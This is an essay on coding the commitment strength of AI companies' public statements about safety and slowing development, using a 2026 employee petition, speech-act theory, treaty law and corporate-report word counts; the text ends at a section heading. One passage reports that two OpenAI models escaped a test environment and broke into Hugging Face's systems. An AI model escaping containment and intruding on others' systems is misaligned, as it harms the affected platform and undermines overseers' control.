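# Coding the commitment strength of AI company statements on safety and restraint

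## What is coded when a company speaks about restraint

The companies that build the most capable AI systems make many public statements about safety, and in the summer of 2026 a good number of these were about slowing down. The statements appear in policy documents, blog posts, podcasts and open letters. Journalists, regulators and researchers want to compare them across companies and over time, which is hard when every speaker uses different words. Content analysis, a social science method for this kind of problem, turns texts into data by applying written rules that other people could apply in the same way. For AI companies, the main thing to code is how far a statement binds whoever made it.

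An invented case shows the difficulty. Five companies are each training a large model, and a reporter asks them about a pause.

- Company A: "We will pause this training run on 1 March and will not resume until outside evaluators publish their results."
- Company B: "We support the proposal for a pause in large training runs."
- Company C: "We will pause this run if the other leading developers pause theirs."
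- Company D: "We hope to be able to pause training where appropriate."
- Company E does not answer, and a search of its public statements turns up nothing.

Only A has said what will happen on 1 March. B has only praised an idea. C's promise may be firm but never require it to act, and D could keep training for years without breaking its word. E's position is still unknown. The headline "AI companies back pause" would hide the differences among the first four, and it would be careless to add that E refuses.

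### Rules that someone else could apply

Klaus Krippendorff's textbook, as quoted in AcaWiki's *Content analysis*, defines content analysis as "a research technique for making replicable and valid inferences from texts". Coding is therefore judged by its reliability, the extent to which independent coders give the same code to the same text, and its validity, the extent to which a code measures what it is meant to measure. *Manifesto Coding Instructions* (Volkens 2002) uses an older definition for election programmes, in which content analysis is the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description" of a text's manifest content. Krippendorff doubts that manifest content exists, because he thinks texts have no qualities independent of a reader.

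One person may read "where appropriate" in a company statement as a formality, while another reads it as a way out of the commitment. Rereading the phrase will not settle the disagreement, so coders follow the rules in a codebook. A codebook is a set of written instructions on what to code, which categories exist and how to decide doubtful cases, usually with a definition and some examples for each category.

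Volkens' handbook is an example of a working codebook. Coders sort every unit of a party's election programme into exactly one of 56 categories. If none seems to fit, they must reread the definitions in the relevant policy area before marking the unit uncodable. They also record every decision the handbook does not cover, so that the next coder can see how they handled the awkward cases.

### The unit of coding

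Before choosing a category, a coder has to know whether it will apply to a whole document, a sentence, or a single claim about a single object. The object is the specific act or policy that a statement is about, such as admitting outside evaluators or joining a coordinated slowdown. According to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety frameworks, Krippendorff regards this choice of unit as the decision that most shapes a content analysis and that readers can least see in its results. That study uses one commitment as its unit.

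Whole documents make poor coding units because they often address several questions. In a post on 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips. He did not back a blanket ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported. A single code for the post would combine his positions on testing, chips and open-weight models.

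Sentences are better units for coding, though where a sentence ends is partly a matter of style. Volkens gives the example "We will cut taxes and reduce our military forces", which coders split into two units because it contains two political ideas. Her handbook calls each unit a "quasi-sentence". A company statement such as "We support international standards and will pause training above the threshold" would also need splitting, because it contains both an endorsement and a promise.

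Coding one claim about one object also keeps a coder from placing people on a single scale, from slowing AI to speeding it up, when they were talking about different things. According to Axios, within two weeks in July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test models before release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended open models, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for broad access to "personal superintelligence". Meanwhile, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies petitioned for tools to slow development. Semafor came close to using such a scale when it reported that Zuckerberg "disagreed" with the petition. The words it quoted were about keeping superintelligence from being restricted to a few institutions, and about a debate full of "doom". Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* also combines the complaint about doom with an argument over who should have access.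 A person can want both wide access and a way to slow development, and Axios described Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, as pursuing both. Based only on the words Semafor quoted, a coder should record Zuckerberg as favouring wide access and leave the entry for pacing tools empty.

Coding each claim separately is slower, coders can disagree about where one claim ends, and a company that says more produces more units. The claim is still usually the safest unit, because an analyst can later combine claim scores into a document score but cannot recover the individual claims from a document score.

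### Stance, force and compliance

Press coverage tends to conflate different questions about a statement. One is stance, which is whether the speaker supports, opposes or has mixed views on the object. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide to classifying political beliefs in text, defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition and distinguishes it from sentiment, the emotional tone. The distinction is useful here because support for restraint often has a grim tone. For example, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" in a comment whose stance on restraint was favourable, since it argued for a coordinated slowdown.

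Force is how far the speaker binds itself. From weakest to strongest, a speaker can acknowledge that a pause may be needed, endorse a pause as a good idea, state an intention to pause, or commit to pausing by promising to do so. The order is based on speech act theory, which studies the things people do by speaking, such as promising.

Compliance is whether the speaker then did what it said, and judging it requires evidence beyond the statement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies against their pledges using public information about their conduct.

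Each of these can vary while another stays the same. Companies A and B take the same stance on a pause, but their statements differ greatly in force. A company could also oppose a pause and still commit to it, by saying "We think this pause is unnecessary, and we will observe it".

OpenAI had pledged to pause development if it reached the "critical" level of its own safety policy, until it could build better controls. The pledge was strong in force, but in July 2026 outsiders could not judge compliance because they could not tell whether the pledge applied. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the critical level, and at the end of July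 OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. Altman did say that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That pause is restraint in conduct, but it does not show that OpenAI kept the pledge, since a company can stop a training run for other reasons.

Critics confuse stance and compliance more often than any other pair. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, on the July petition: "It is their company. They could just stop." The complaint may be fair as politics, but the signatories had promised nothing about their own training runs. The right entry for compliance is therefore "not applicable", and entering "failed" would record the coder's opinion about hypocrisy.

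### Steps in order, at unknown distances

The four steps of force form an ordinal scale, meaning that their order is known but the distances between them are not. *Silent Revision* similarly ranks commitments from "must" down to "may". Nobody has shown that moving from acknowledging to endorsing adds as much obligation as moving from intending to committing, and the second move plausibly adds much more.

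Analysts nonetheless like to number the steps 1 to 4 and take averages. Suppose company X has made one acknowledgment and one commitment, while company Y has made one endorsement and one statement of intent. The table gives their average scores under three numberings that all keep the steps in order.

| Numbers for the four steps | Average for X | Average for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
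| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 5.5 |

The same statements can produce a tie, a lead for X or a lead for Y, depending on how the steps are spaced. An analyst who uses an average therefore needs to justify it, perhaps by showing that the ranking holds under any reasonable spacing. It will hold whenever one company's share of statements at or above each step is at least as large as the other's. Otherwise, it is more honest to report the share of statements that reach a named step, such as "intends or higher", because that figure does not depend on the spacing.

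### Who is speaking

The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a good test of how to code speaker authority, meaning whether a statement binds the company, expresses an executive's own view or comes from employees. Its signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI development could outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on "the technical and governance tools" that pacing automated AI development would require.

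That is a request for tools. Nolan noted that it did not ask any company to slow down at that moment, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told her that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) still reported a call for a slowdown in its headline. A coder who relied on that headline would have recorded the wrong object for more than a thousand people.

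*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the launch on 28 July, recorded 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Some signatories were very senior, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. But they signed as individuals, and the petition's website carried a notice that the comments were personal and did not necessarily represent any company's views.

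Anthropic and OpenAI then responded as companies. Anthropic posted, "We support this petition." OpenAI wrote that AI might one day accelerate so fast that the world would need to pace it, and added, "We hope to contribute to work led by the U.S. government". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces both posts and counts each as an endorsement, as does The Next Web. Judging by the wording, only Anthropic's post is plainly an endorsement. OpenAI's is favourable but weaker, because it acknowledges only a possible future need and expresses a hope to contribute. Neither company committed to slowing AI development.

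Meta shows why authority needs its own entry. Its chief scientist signed on the same day that its chief executive complained of "doom", and the company declined to comment when CNN asked, according to ABC7 Los Angeles. The chief scientist supports pacing tools, but the chief executive was speaking about something else, so there is no single Meta position to code.

Executives' remarks are the hardest to attribute. When Altman told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," his "we" could have meant OpenAI, the industry or everybody. Even good reporting can blur the distinction between a company and its employees. One Axios article says OpenAI helped shape the petition's language, while another attributes that help to OpenAI researchers. Volkens avoids the problem by leaving party leaders' introductions uncoded, on the ground that only the programme itself has the party's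 authority. AI companies have no equivalent of a party convention to ratify a text, and much of what they disclose about restraint comes out in interviews. It seems better to code executives' remarks and label them as such than to exclude them.

### What weakens a statement, and what is missing

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim or promise without naming a condition, such as "may", "aim to" or "where appropriate". In comments reprinted by thezvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the petition's "may need" "weasely" but conceded that such phrases are usually needed to get signatures. Hedges can also express honest uncertainty, since the signatories may not know whether society will need the time. Coders record the hedge without trying to infer the motive.

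A condition is a stated event or act by others on which the promised conduct depends. Company C's offer includes one, as do the "if-then commitments" in developers' safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these commitments as protocols that trigger specific responses when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. Borderline cases are phrases that sound like conditions but don't specify what would trigger the promised conduct. For example, OpenAI's "at some point in the future" doesn't specify the level of acceleration at which pacing would begin, so it is coded as a hedge.

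Precision is how clearly a statement specifies who will do what and by when, so that an outsider could check whether it was done. Company A's statement has a date, an action and an end point. "We will always put safety first" is worded as a firm promise but contains nothing specific to check. Force, conditions, precision and speaker authority together make up commitment strength, which is how strongly a statement binds its speaker overall.

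Silence means that a documented search found no statement on the object. It is missing information and has no place on the scale of force. Scoring Company E at zero would rank it below Company D, even though Company D has not bound itself to anything either. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) sensibly let annotators mark a writer as neutral only on positive evidence of neutrality, with a separate option for tweets that gave no clue, but later merged the two answers. Doing the same for company statements would erase the difference between a firm that has declared itself neutral and one for which no statement was found.

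Coders can make the same mistake with missing signatures. Anthropic did not sign a letter supporting open-weight models that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others backed in July 2026. Willison recorded that the company published its own position three days later, warning about misuse of such models and stating that it had "never advocated for a ban" on them. A coder who had entered the missing signature as opposition would have had to change the entry to something closer to "mixed".

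## What makes wording binding in speech-act theory and treaty law

Company A promised to stop a training run on 1 March, while Company B supported a proposal for a pause. Only Company A would have broken its word if it had kept training on 2 March. Philosophers of language and international lawyers have both tried to explain this difference. For the lawyers the question is practical, because governments argue over a single verb when they negotiate a treaty, and later over what that verb obliges them to do.

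### What a promise does

The English philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people often act by speaking, as when they make a bet, apologise or name a ship. He called acts such as promising and vowing "commissives", whose point is "to commit the speaker to a certain course of action". Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, kept that definition but rebuilt the rest of Austin's scheme. For Searle, someone who promises undertakes an obligation. Someone who asserts something vouches only for its truth, and an "expressive" act, such as thanking or deploring, conveys an attitude. Neither obliges the speaker to do anything afterwards.

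Searle explains the difference between promising and asserting with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list his wife wrote, while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Suppose the wife's list says "bacon" but the man takes pork chops, and the detective mistakenly writes "bacon". The detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list. The shopper can't fix his by changing his wife's list, because his job was to make the shopping match it. A promise works like the wife's list. If Company A breaks its promise by training through March, it cannot undo the breach by editing the web page where it made the promise.

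Statements of support, such as Anthropic's "We support this petition", belong with the expressives. *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic* (Searle and Vanderveken, 1985) describes the most common use of "endorse" as expressing approval or support, for example for a political candidate. Searle had already removed "favor" and "intend" from Austin's list of commissive verbs.

Wording alone does not always settle which act a speaker has performed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a forecast or an order. Similarly, "We will slow down once models can improve themselves" might be a promise or a prediction. A word list that counts every "will" would miss the difference.

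Under one of Searle and Vanderveken's rules, a promise has to be about the speaker's own future conduct. A speaker can't promise that someone else will act, only to make sure that they do. So a chief executive who announces that "the industry will slow down" has made a prediction. Altman's "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" is not a promise either, even if his "we" meant OpenAI alone, because "may have to" describes a possible need.

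Coders do not have to decide whether the speaker was sincere. Searle argues that a person who promises expresses an intention even if he does not have it, and that the promise still counts. Searle and Vanderveken also distinguish openly refusing to promise, which is a speech act, from saying nothing.

### Degrees of strength

Speech acts of the same kind can differ in strength. Somebody who insists that you leave is trying harder to get you to go than somebody who suggests it. Searle and Vanderveken gave common English verbs a rough score of +1, 0 or −1 within each kind. Among the commissives, "promise", "pledge", "vow" and "swear" score +1, while "commit", "accept" and "consent" score 0. They put "promise" above "commit" because a person who promises takes on an obligation as well as a plan of action.

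No commissive on their list scores −1. They suspect that English has little use for a verb for committing oneself weakly, since people say "I solemnly promise" but never "I half-heartedly promise". Speakers who want to make a weak commitment do so indirectly, for example by saying "I intend to do it, but I can't promise to." Company D's "We hope to be able to pause" expresses a weak commitment in much the same way.

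These scores only compare acts of the same kind. "We support a pause" does not belong at −1 on the scale for promises, because it isn't a promise at all. The four steps of force, by contrast, cover several kinds of act. Acknowledging asserts something, endorsing expresses approval, stating an intention reports a plan, and only committing is a commissive. The steps are ordered by how much each obliges the speaker afterwards. Coders can reasonably adopt this order, but they cannot claim to have taken it from a scale in the theory. Searle thought the word "force" misleading, because it suggests a single line from weak to strong when speech acts vary along several lines that cross.

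For the phrases that companies use most, the theory suggests the following readings.

| Phrase | What the speaker does | What would put the speaker in the wrong | Usual code for force |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will pause" | Undertakes to pause, provided the pause is definite and within the company's control | Not pausing | Commits |
| "We intend to pause" | Reports a present plan | Never having had the plan | Intends |
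| "We aim to pause" | Names a goal | Never having had the goal | Intends, with a hedge |
| "We support a pause" | Expresses approval | Feigning the approval | Endorses |

Searle and Vanderveken argue that, strictly, a person keeps a promise only if he acts because of it. Someone who promises to visit on Wednesday, forgets, and comes that day anyway to borrow money has not kept his promise. Their formal system drops this requirement as too complicated and treats a promise as kept once the speaker does what he promised. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face break-in raises a similar doubt about whether the company acted because of a promise. Anyone coding compliance may have to use the simpler test too, since outsiders can often see what a company did but seldom why.

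### Obligation, precision and delegation

Treaty scholars consider more than the verb in a commitment, because governments want to know what happens if another government breaks its word. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international commitments along three dimensions. Obligation means a rule legally binds those who accept it. Precision means the rule defines unambiguously what they must do. Delegation means they have given third parties authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules.

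Each dimension is a matter of degree. The table condenses the longer scales that Abbott and colleagues set out, using dispute settlement for delegation.

| Dimension | Strong end | Middle | Weak end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Unconditional duty, with clear intent to create a legal tie | Escape clauses, contingent duties, wording such as "endeavor" | Express denial of any legal intent |
| Precision | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain | Broad discretion | Nobody can determine whether conduct complies |
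| Delegation | Courts that issue binding decisions | Non-binding arbitration, then mediation | Pure political bargaining |

The treaties on the ozone layer differ mainly in precision. The 1985 Vienna Convention was legally binding, but most of its commitments were general or only urged governments to act, and no independent body had authority over them. The Montreal Protocol added detailed rules two years later. It was also binding and gave third parties little authority.

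Obligation can also vary on its own. Abbott and colleagues score the American–Soviet arms control treaties as high on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation. They give the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a set of East–West undertakings on security and human rights, the same scores for precision and delegation, but its signatories stated openly that it was not legally binding. The Montreal Protocol and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property differ in delegation. Both are binding and precise, but only the trade agreement comes with a tribunal that can rule on disputes.

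Scoring three dimensions as high or low gives eight possible combinations. Abbott and colleagues rank these roughly, giving most weight to obligation and least to precision, but warn against treating the order as strict. For instance, they see no general answer to whether a vague but binding treaty is more legalised than a detailed but non-binding plan. Company statements pose the same problem. "We will always put safety first" is firm but vague, while "We hope to publish test results within 30 days of each release" is precise but weak. Ranking them with a single number requires deciding how much weight to give precision, so it is better to report the components of commitment strength side by side.

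A more precise rule does not always constrain behavior more. Abbott and colleagues point out that a rule to "drive slowly" may slow drivers down more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if they would normally drive at 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40. Careful drafting can also create loopholes. Still, vagueness does more harm where there is no court, because the people bound by a rule can then interpret it themselves. Companies are usually in this position with their own safety policies. OpenAI, for instance, judged for itself whether its pledge to pause applied.

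Not everyone accepts that obligation comes in degrees. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, treats legal status as either-or, but allows that an agreement's demands and monitoring arrangements vary continuously. The legal scholar Jan Klabbers, whom he cites, draws on David Hume's remark that half rights and half obligations are "perfect absurdities" in law. The dispute matters less for company statements, most of which create no treaty-like duty of any degree. A coder can record whether a statement has legal force as yes or no, and use the four steps only to rate how strongly the wording commits the speaker.

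Raustiala also separates the form of an agreement from how much it demands, since some binding agreements only require what governments were already doing. Force is likewise a poor measure of ambition in company statements, because a company could get the top code for force by promising to keep testing its models as it does now.

### Weak provisions inside a binding treaty

Bodansky's *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement* separates three questions about the 2015 agreement, the main international treaty on climate change: whether it is a treaty, whether a particular sentence in it creates a duty, and whether anybody can enforce that duty. The agreement is a treaty, so it binds the countries that join it, but it doesn't follow that every sentence creates a duty or that every duty can be enforced. Bodansky argues that two critics conflated these questions. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former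 president of the American Society of International Law, called the agreement "essentially a statement of good intentions", and the international lawyer Richard Falk called it voluntary.

Rajamani (2016), in *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, who had advised the UN secretariat on drafting at the negotiations, sorts its provisions into hard obligations, soft obligations and "non-obligations", with no sharp line between them. She uses six markers:

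- Location: whether the provision stands in the preamble, which gives context, or in the operative part, which can create duties.
- Subject: whether it addresses "each Party", "all Parties", a group of countries or nobody in particular.
- Normative content: whether it sets any requirement or standard.
- Language: whether the verb is mandatory, like "shall", or advisory, like "should" and "encourage".
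- Precision: whether phrases such as "as appropriate" leave countries room to interpret it in their own favour.
- Oversight: whether there are procedures for reporting, review and compliance.

Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, on national plans for cutting emissions, shows why a coder should read past the first verb. It opens with "Each Party shall", which is about as firm as treaty language gets, but what follows is a duty to prepare, communicate and maintain contributions "that it intends to achieve". The next sentence obliges countries to pursue measures at home "with the aim of achieving the objectives" of those contributions. Countries must therefore make plans and pursue measures, and Rajamani finds a good-faith expectation that they will try to reach their targets, but they have no duty to reach them. The European Union and small island states had wanted that duty included, but the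 United States, China and India refused.

A company could write a sentence with the same structure: "We will maintain a policy under which we intend to pause dangerous training." This commits the company only to having a policy, but a coder who relied on the word "will" would record a commitment to pause.

A provision is also weaker when it doesn't name who must act. Under Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement, "Support shall be provided" to developing countries, but Rajamani observes that the wording makes no country responsible for providing it. "Safety testing will be expanded" also omits who will act, and coders should not assume it is the company that published the sentence.

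The lawyers agree about most of the verbs in the agreement. They part company over "will".

| Verb | Bodansky | Rajamani |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Generally creates a legal duty | Typically creates rights and obligations |
| will | States goals, values or expectations | Implies a promise or an expectation |
| should | Recommends | Recommends |
| encourage | Recommends, more weakly | Recommends |
| recognise, acknowledge | States a shared opinion | States a shared understanding, with no obligation |

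The disagreement is over Article 4.3, under which each country's next climate plan "will represent a progression" beyond its current one. Rajamani reads this as a strong signal that falls short of a duty, because the negotiators had considered "shall" and rejected it. We rarely have such evidence for a company. Its "we will" may be the firmest wording anyone thought of, since few people write "we shall" in a blog post. "Shall" would not help much by itself either. Countries used it in the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, and Bodansky notes that it created no legal duty there because the accord was not a binding instrument.

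### "Shall" or "should" in Article 4.4

A famous argument over a verb came in the last hours of the Paris climate conference. The French hosts had presented a final text that countries could accept or reject but not amend. Article 4.4 used "shall" for rich countries' targets to cut emissions across their whole economies and "should" for developing countries' efforts. The United States could not accept the "shall", but changing it might have led other countries to seek changes of their own.

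After what Rajamani calls "furious huddling" in the room and high-level talks outside it, the secretariat declared the "shall" a typographical error and changed it to "should". Bodansky also describes the change as correcting an error that had made a provision binding when it was meant to be non-binding.

The United States had already put forward a target of the kind that Article 4.4 describes, so the verb made little difference to its plans for emissions. But American negotiators wanted an agreement that the president could join without going back to the Senate, according to Bodansky, and a new legal duty to adopt such a target might have made that impossible.

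A coder would be right to give the "should" in the final text a low score for obligation, but wrong to infer that the United States did not intend to cut emissions. A speaker may choose a weak verb because of who has to approve the text, and a company's lawyers might prefer "aim to" for similar reasons.

*Comma but Differentiated Responsibilities* (Biniaz, 2016), a compendium by a lawyer at the US State Department, collects punctuation and thirty other ways climate negotiators settled their differences through wording. Some of these work because each side can read the text its own way. Bodansky recounts that in 2011 governments agreed to negotiate "an agreed outcome with legal force", a phrase with no accepted meaning, so both supporters and opponents of a new treaty could keep their positions.

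Bodansky finds no definitive answer in the empirical research on whether binding language improves conduct. Legal duties may make backing out more damaging to a country's reputation, and they can help campaigners at home, but they may also lead countries to promise less or not join. Bodansky cites the Helsinki Final Act as one of the most successful human rights instruments, even though it was never legally binding. Its regular review conferences gave activists a basis for organising and kept attention on the Soviet bloc's record. A company pledge with modest wording and regular outside review might likewise influence conduct more than a solemn one that nobody checks.

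### When a public statement binds a state

A government can sometimes bind itself without a treaty. In the early 1970s, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. During 1974, the French president and his ministers publicly said that France would end atmospheric testing after that year's series. In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the court held that these statements had created a legal obligation, although no other state had accepted them or given anything in return. The obligation depended on France's intention to be bound, which the court found in the wording and circumstances of the statements. The court added that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively.

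In 2006 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works to codify international law, adopted guiding principles on when unilateral declarations by states are binding. A declaration can be oral or written. The speaker needs authority to bind the state, which heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have by virtue of their office. The terms must be clear and specific, and if the scope of the obligation is in doubt, it must be read narrowly. The state may not revoke the declaration arbitrarily.

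These tests resemble a codebook. They cover speaker authority, precision and force, and they include a rule to choose the weaker reading in doubtful cases. Coders could sensibly borrow that rule. When a sentence could be either a promise or a forecast and the context doesn't show which, they would record the lower step and note the doubt.

France was bound because international law gives a state's public word legal force, but no equivalent rule turns a chief executive's public statement about slowing down into a duty owed to the world at large. National laws on contracts, consumer protection or securities may give some company statements legal consequences, but each has its own tests. Authority is also harder to establish in a company, as Altman's ambiguous "we" showed.

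### Two studies that coded wording by hand

Economists and political scientists have applied distinctions like these to large numbers of provisions. In *Beyond the WTO?* (2010), Henrik Horn, Petros Mavroidis and André Sapir examined 28 trade agreements, half signed by the European Union and half by the United States. They divided the possible contents into 52 policy areas, 14 within the World Trade Organization's existing remit and 38 outside it, such as labour standards and environmental protection. They recorded whether each agreement covered each area and then whether the wording created an obligation that a party could enforce.

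The two codes ranked the agreements differently. In the 38 areas outside the organization's remit, the European agreements had almost four times as many provisions as the American ones. Many of the European provisions were too loosely worded to enforce, a pattern that Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir call "legal inflation". When they counted only enforceable provisions, the American agreements had more. Counting the safety topics that each company mentions could mislead in the same way, by ranking highest the company that mentions the most. Their study examined only the texts of the agreements, so it doesn't show whether governments did more where the wording was enforceable.

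It is hard to tell whether flexible wording weakens compliance, because negotiators tend to save it for the provisions that will be hardest to carry out. If governments then neglect those provisions, either the wording or the difficulty of the task may be the cause. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided much of this problem by studying a document that governments had barely altered. The Paris Principles, which are unrelated to the climate agreement, set out how a country should design a national human rights institution. A handful of practitioners drafted them over a couple of days in 1991, and two years later governments adopted them wholesale in a non-binding resolution of the UN General Assembly.

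Some of the principles are firm, such as the one that an institution "shall" have a broad mandate set out in a constitution or a law. Others are flexible, such as the one that an institution "may" have the power to hear complaints. Linos and Pegram write in a summary for the political science site Good Authority that they coded 22 provisions in more than 100 national institutions, and that law students helped read the founding charters.

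The probability that a country would adopt a provision rose from 55 to 74 per cent for strongly recommended provisions, but stayed flat or fell for weakly recommended ones. For example, a firm provision giving institutions the job of advising on legislation appears in 63 per cent of those set up before the principles and 79 per cent of those set up afterwards. Changes over time could reflect a wider trend in how countries designed these bodies, but Linos and Pegram report that fixed effects models, which are statistical models with stricter controls, support the result.

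Politicians paid attention to how strongly the Paris Principles were worded. When Chile set up an institution that could not hear individual complaints, the minister who introduced the bill argued that the Principles did not make that power indispensable. Some authoritarian governments went further and used the flexible provisions to leave out safeguards they would otherwise have created. A weak recommendation can therefore do more harm than no recommendation, because a reluctant government can cite it.

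This is the best evidence here that firm wording can matter without legal force. However, the drafters may have reserved "shall" for the features they thought most important, and governments may have agreed with them for reasons unrelated to the verb. Much of the coding also relied on founding charters, which can give an institution powers it never uses.

### From treaties to posts

The Article 4.4 dispute shows how much treaty lawyers can infer from a verb when they know which alternatives the negotiators fought over. Outsiders seldom have that history for a chief executive's post, so they can't tell whether "we hope to" replaced "we will" after a meeting with the lawyers or was the first phrase that came to mind. The choice among "aim", "seek" and "strive" probably reflects the writer's habits more than the company's position, so coders should treat the three as equivalent.

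Some company texts are closer to treaties than others. Safety frameworks go through formal revisions, and comparing versions can show where "will" became "may". The July petition for pacing tools also resembled a negotiated text, because its wording had to be acceptable to signatories from rival companies. Small differences in wording deserve more weight in documents like these than in an answer on a podcast.

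Most of Rajamani's markers also apply to company statements, because subject, normative content, verb and precision can be coded in any sentence in which someone says what they will do. Location needs adapting because company statements have no preamble, but a promise in the numbered requirements of a safety policy still differs from one in the chief executive's introduction to it. Oversight is worth a separate entry. Company A promised to keep its training run paused until outside evaluators published their results, which gives other people some control over when the pause ends. If it had promised to wait until it was satisfied that the model was safe, the verb would have been just as firm, but the company alone would have decided when to end the pause.

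The result about human rights institutions is the hardest to apply to AI companies. Linos and Pegram could learn about the effect of wording because the governments in their study had not chosen it. AI companies write their own promises and can reserve firm verbs for things they already plan to do. For example, a company that announces "we will publish a safety report for every new model" may already be working on the next report.

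## How commitment is measured in corporate reports

Finance researchers have spent years trying to measure how companies word their statements. They mostly study annual reports and the separate reports that many firms publish on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Nobody could read all of these closely, so most of the methods rely on software, from simple word counts to language models. Researchers could adapt any of them to AI companies' documents, but the methods measure different things, as one invented sentence shows:

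"We will always strive to have outside experts test our most powerful models before release, and last year they tested three."

A careful human coder would record the first half as a hedged statement of intention, because "strive" expresses a goal. The coder would also rate its precision low, since it doesn't specify who the experts are or which models count as the most powerful. The second half only reports what happened last year.

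### Counting modal words

The simplest method counts words from a list. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) presents six word lists for use on 10-Ks, the annual reports that publicly traded American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. One has 19 "strong modal" words, such as "always", "must" and "will", and another has 27 "weak modal" words, such as "could", "might" and "possibly". Loughran and McDonald applied the lists to 50,115 filings from 1994 to 2008, which contained 2.5 billion words.

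A filing's basic score is the share of its words that are on a given list. In the average filing, strong modal words made up 0.26 per cent of the text and weak ones 0.43 per cent. The invented sentence has 21 words, of which two ("will" and "always") are on the strong list and none is on the weak list. It therefore scores 9.5 per cent on the strong list and zero on the weak one, although it commits the company only to an effort. "We commit to outside testing of every model before release" binds the company much more, yet it scores zero on both lists.

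A single sentence is a harsh test of the score, which is meant for documents that typically run to 20,000 words, where random errors partly cancel out. But if a company's writers habitually use "will strive", the errors are not random, and the count will consistently overstate how firm the company's commitments are.

Loughran and McDonald also tried a weighted score, which gives each word in a document this value:

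weight = [(1 + log *tf*) ÷ (1 + log *a*)] × log(*N* ÷ *df*)

Here *tf* is how often the word appears in the document, *a* is the document's average word count, *N* is the number of documents and *df* is the number that contain the word. The first part limits the effect of repetition, so ten uses of a word count for about 3.3 times as much as one. The second part reduces the weight of common words, and a word that appears in every document gets a weight of zero. This weighting removes a lot of noise when measuring tone, but it would be a poor choice for measuring commitment, since "will" probably appears in nearly every AI safety policy and would count for almost nothing.

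The two modal lists had similar statistical associations, as the results for the basic score show.

| Outcome | More strong modal words | More weak modal words |
|---|---|---|
| Share return over the four days from filing, relative to the market | Lower | Lower |
| Trading volume over the same days | No clear link | No clear link |
| Volatility of the share price over the next year | Higher | Higher |
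| Later disclosure of a serious weakness in accounting controls | More likely | No clear link |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging accounting fraud | No clear link | No clear link |

The links between modal words and returns are small. Based on the published coefficients, a filing one standard deviation higher in strong modal words had a four-day return about 0.16 percentage points lower, and one standard deviation higher in weak modal words went with a return about 0.13 points lower.

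Returns were lower and share prices more volatile after filings with more strong modal words, and also after filings with more weak ones, so the two lists don't seem to capture opposite ends of a scale of firmness. Perhaps managers use both when they write about an uncertain future. Either way, an analyst can't subtract the weak count from the strong one and call the result commitment. *Annual report readability, tone ambiguity, and the cost of borrowing* reasonably cites the weak modal findings as evidence about ambiguous text, which it treats as a risk to investors trying to understand a company, but this use of the list has little to do with promises.

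Loughran and McDonald made their lists because an older one, the Harvard dictionary, worked badly on financial text. Almost three-quarters of the "negative" words it found in 10-Ks were not negative in that setting. They included "tax", "board" and the "vice" in "vice-president". For one mining company, "mine" made up more than a quarter of the negative count.

The same thing could happen if someone applied the finance word lists to AI companies' statements. Loughran and McDonald's own negative list includes "critical", which is the name of a risk level in OpenAI's safety policy. *Silent Revision* avoids some of these problems by ranking the modal wording of each commitment separately, but a person still has to decide what each "must" applies to.

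### Hedges that make a claim more accurate

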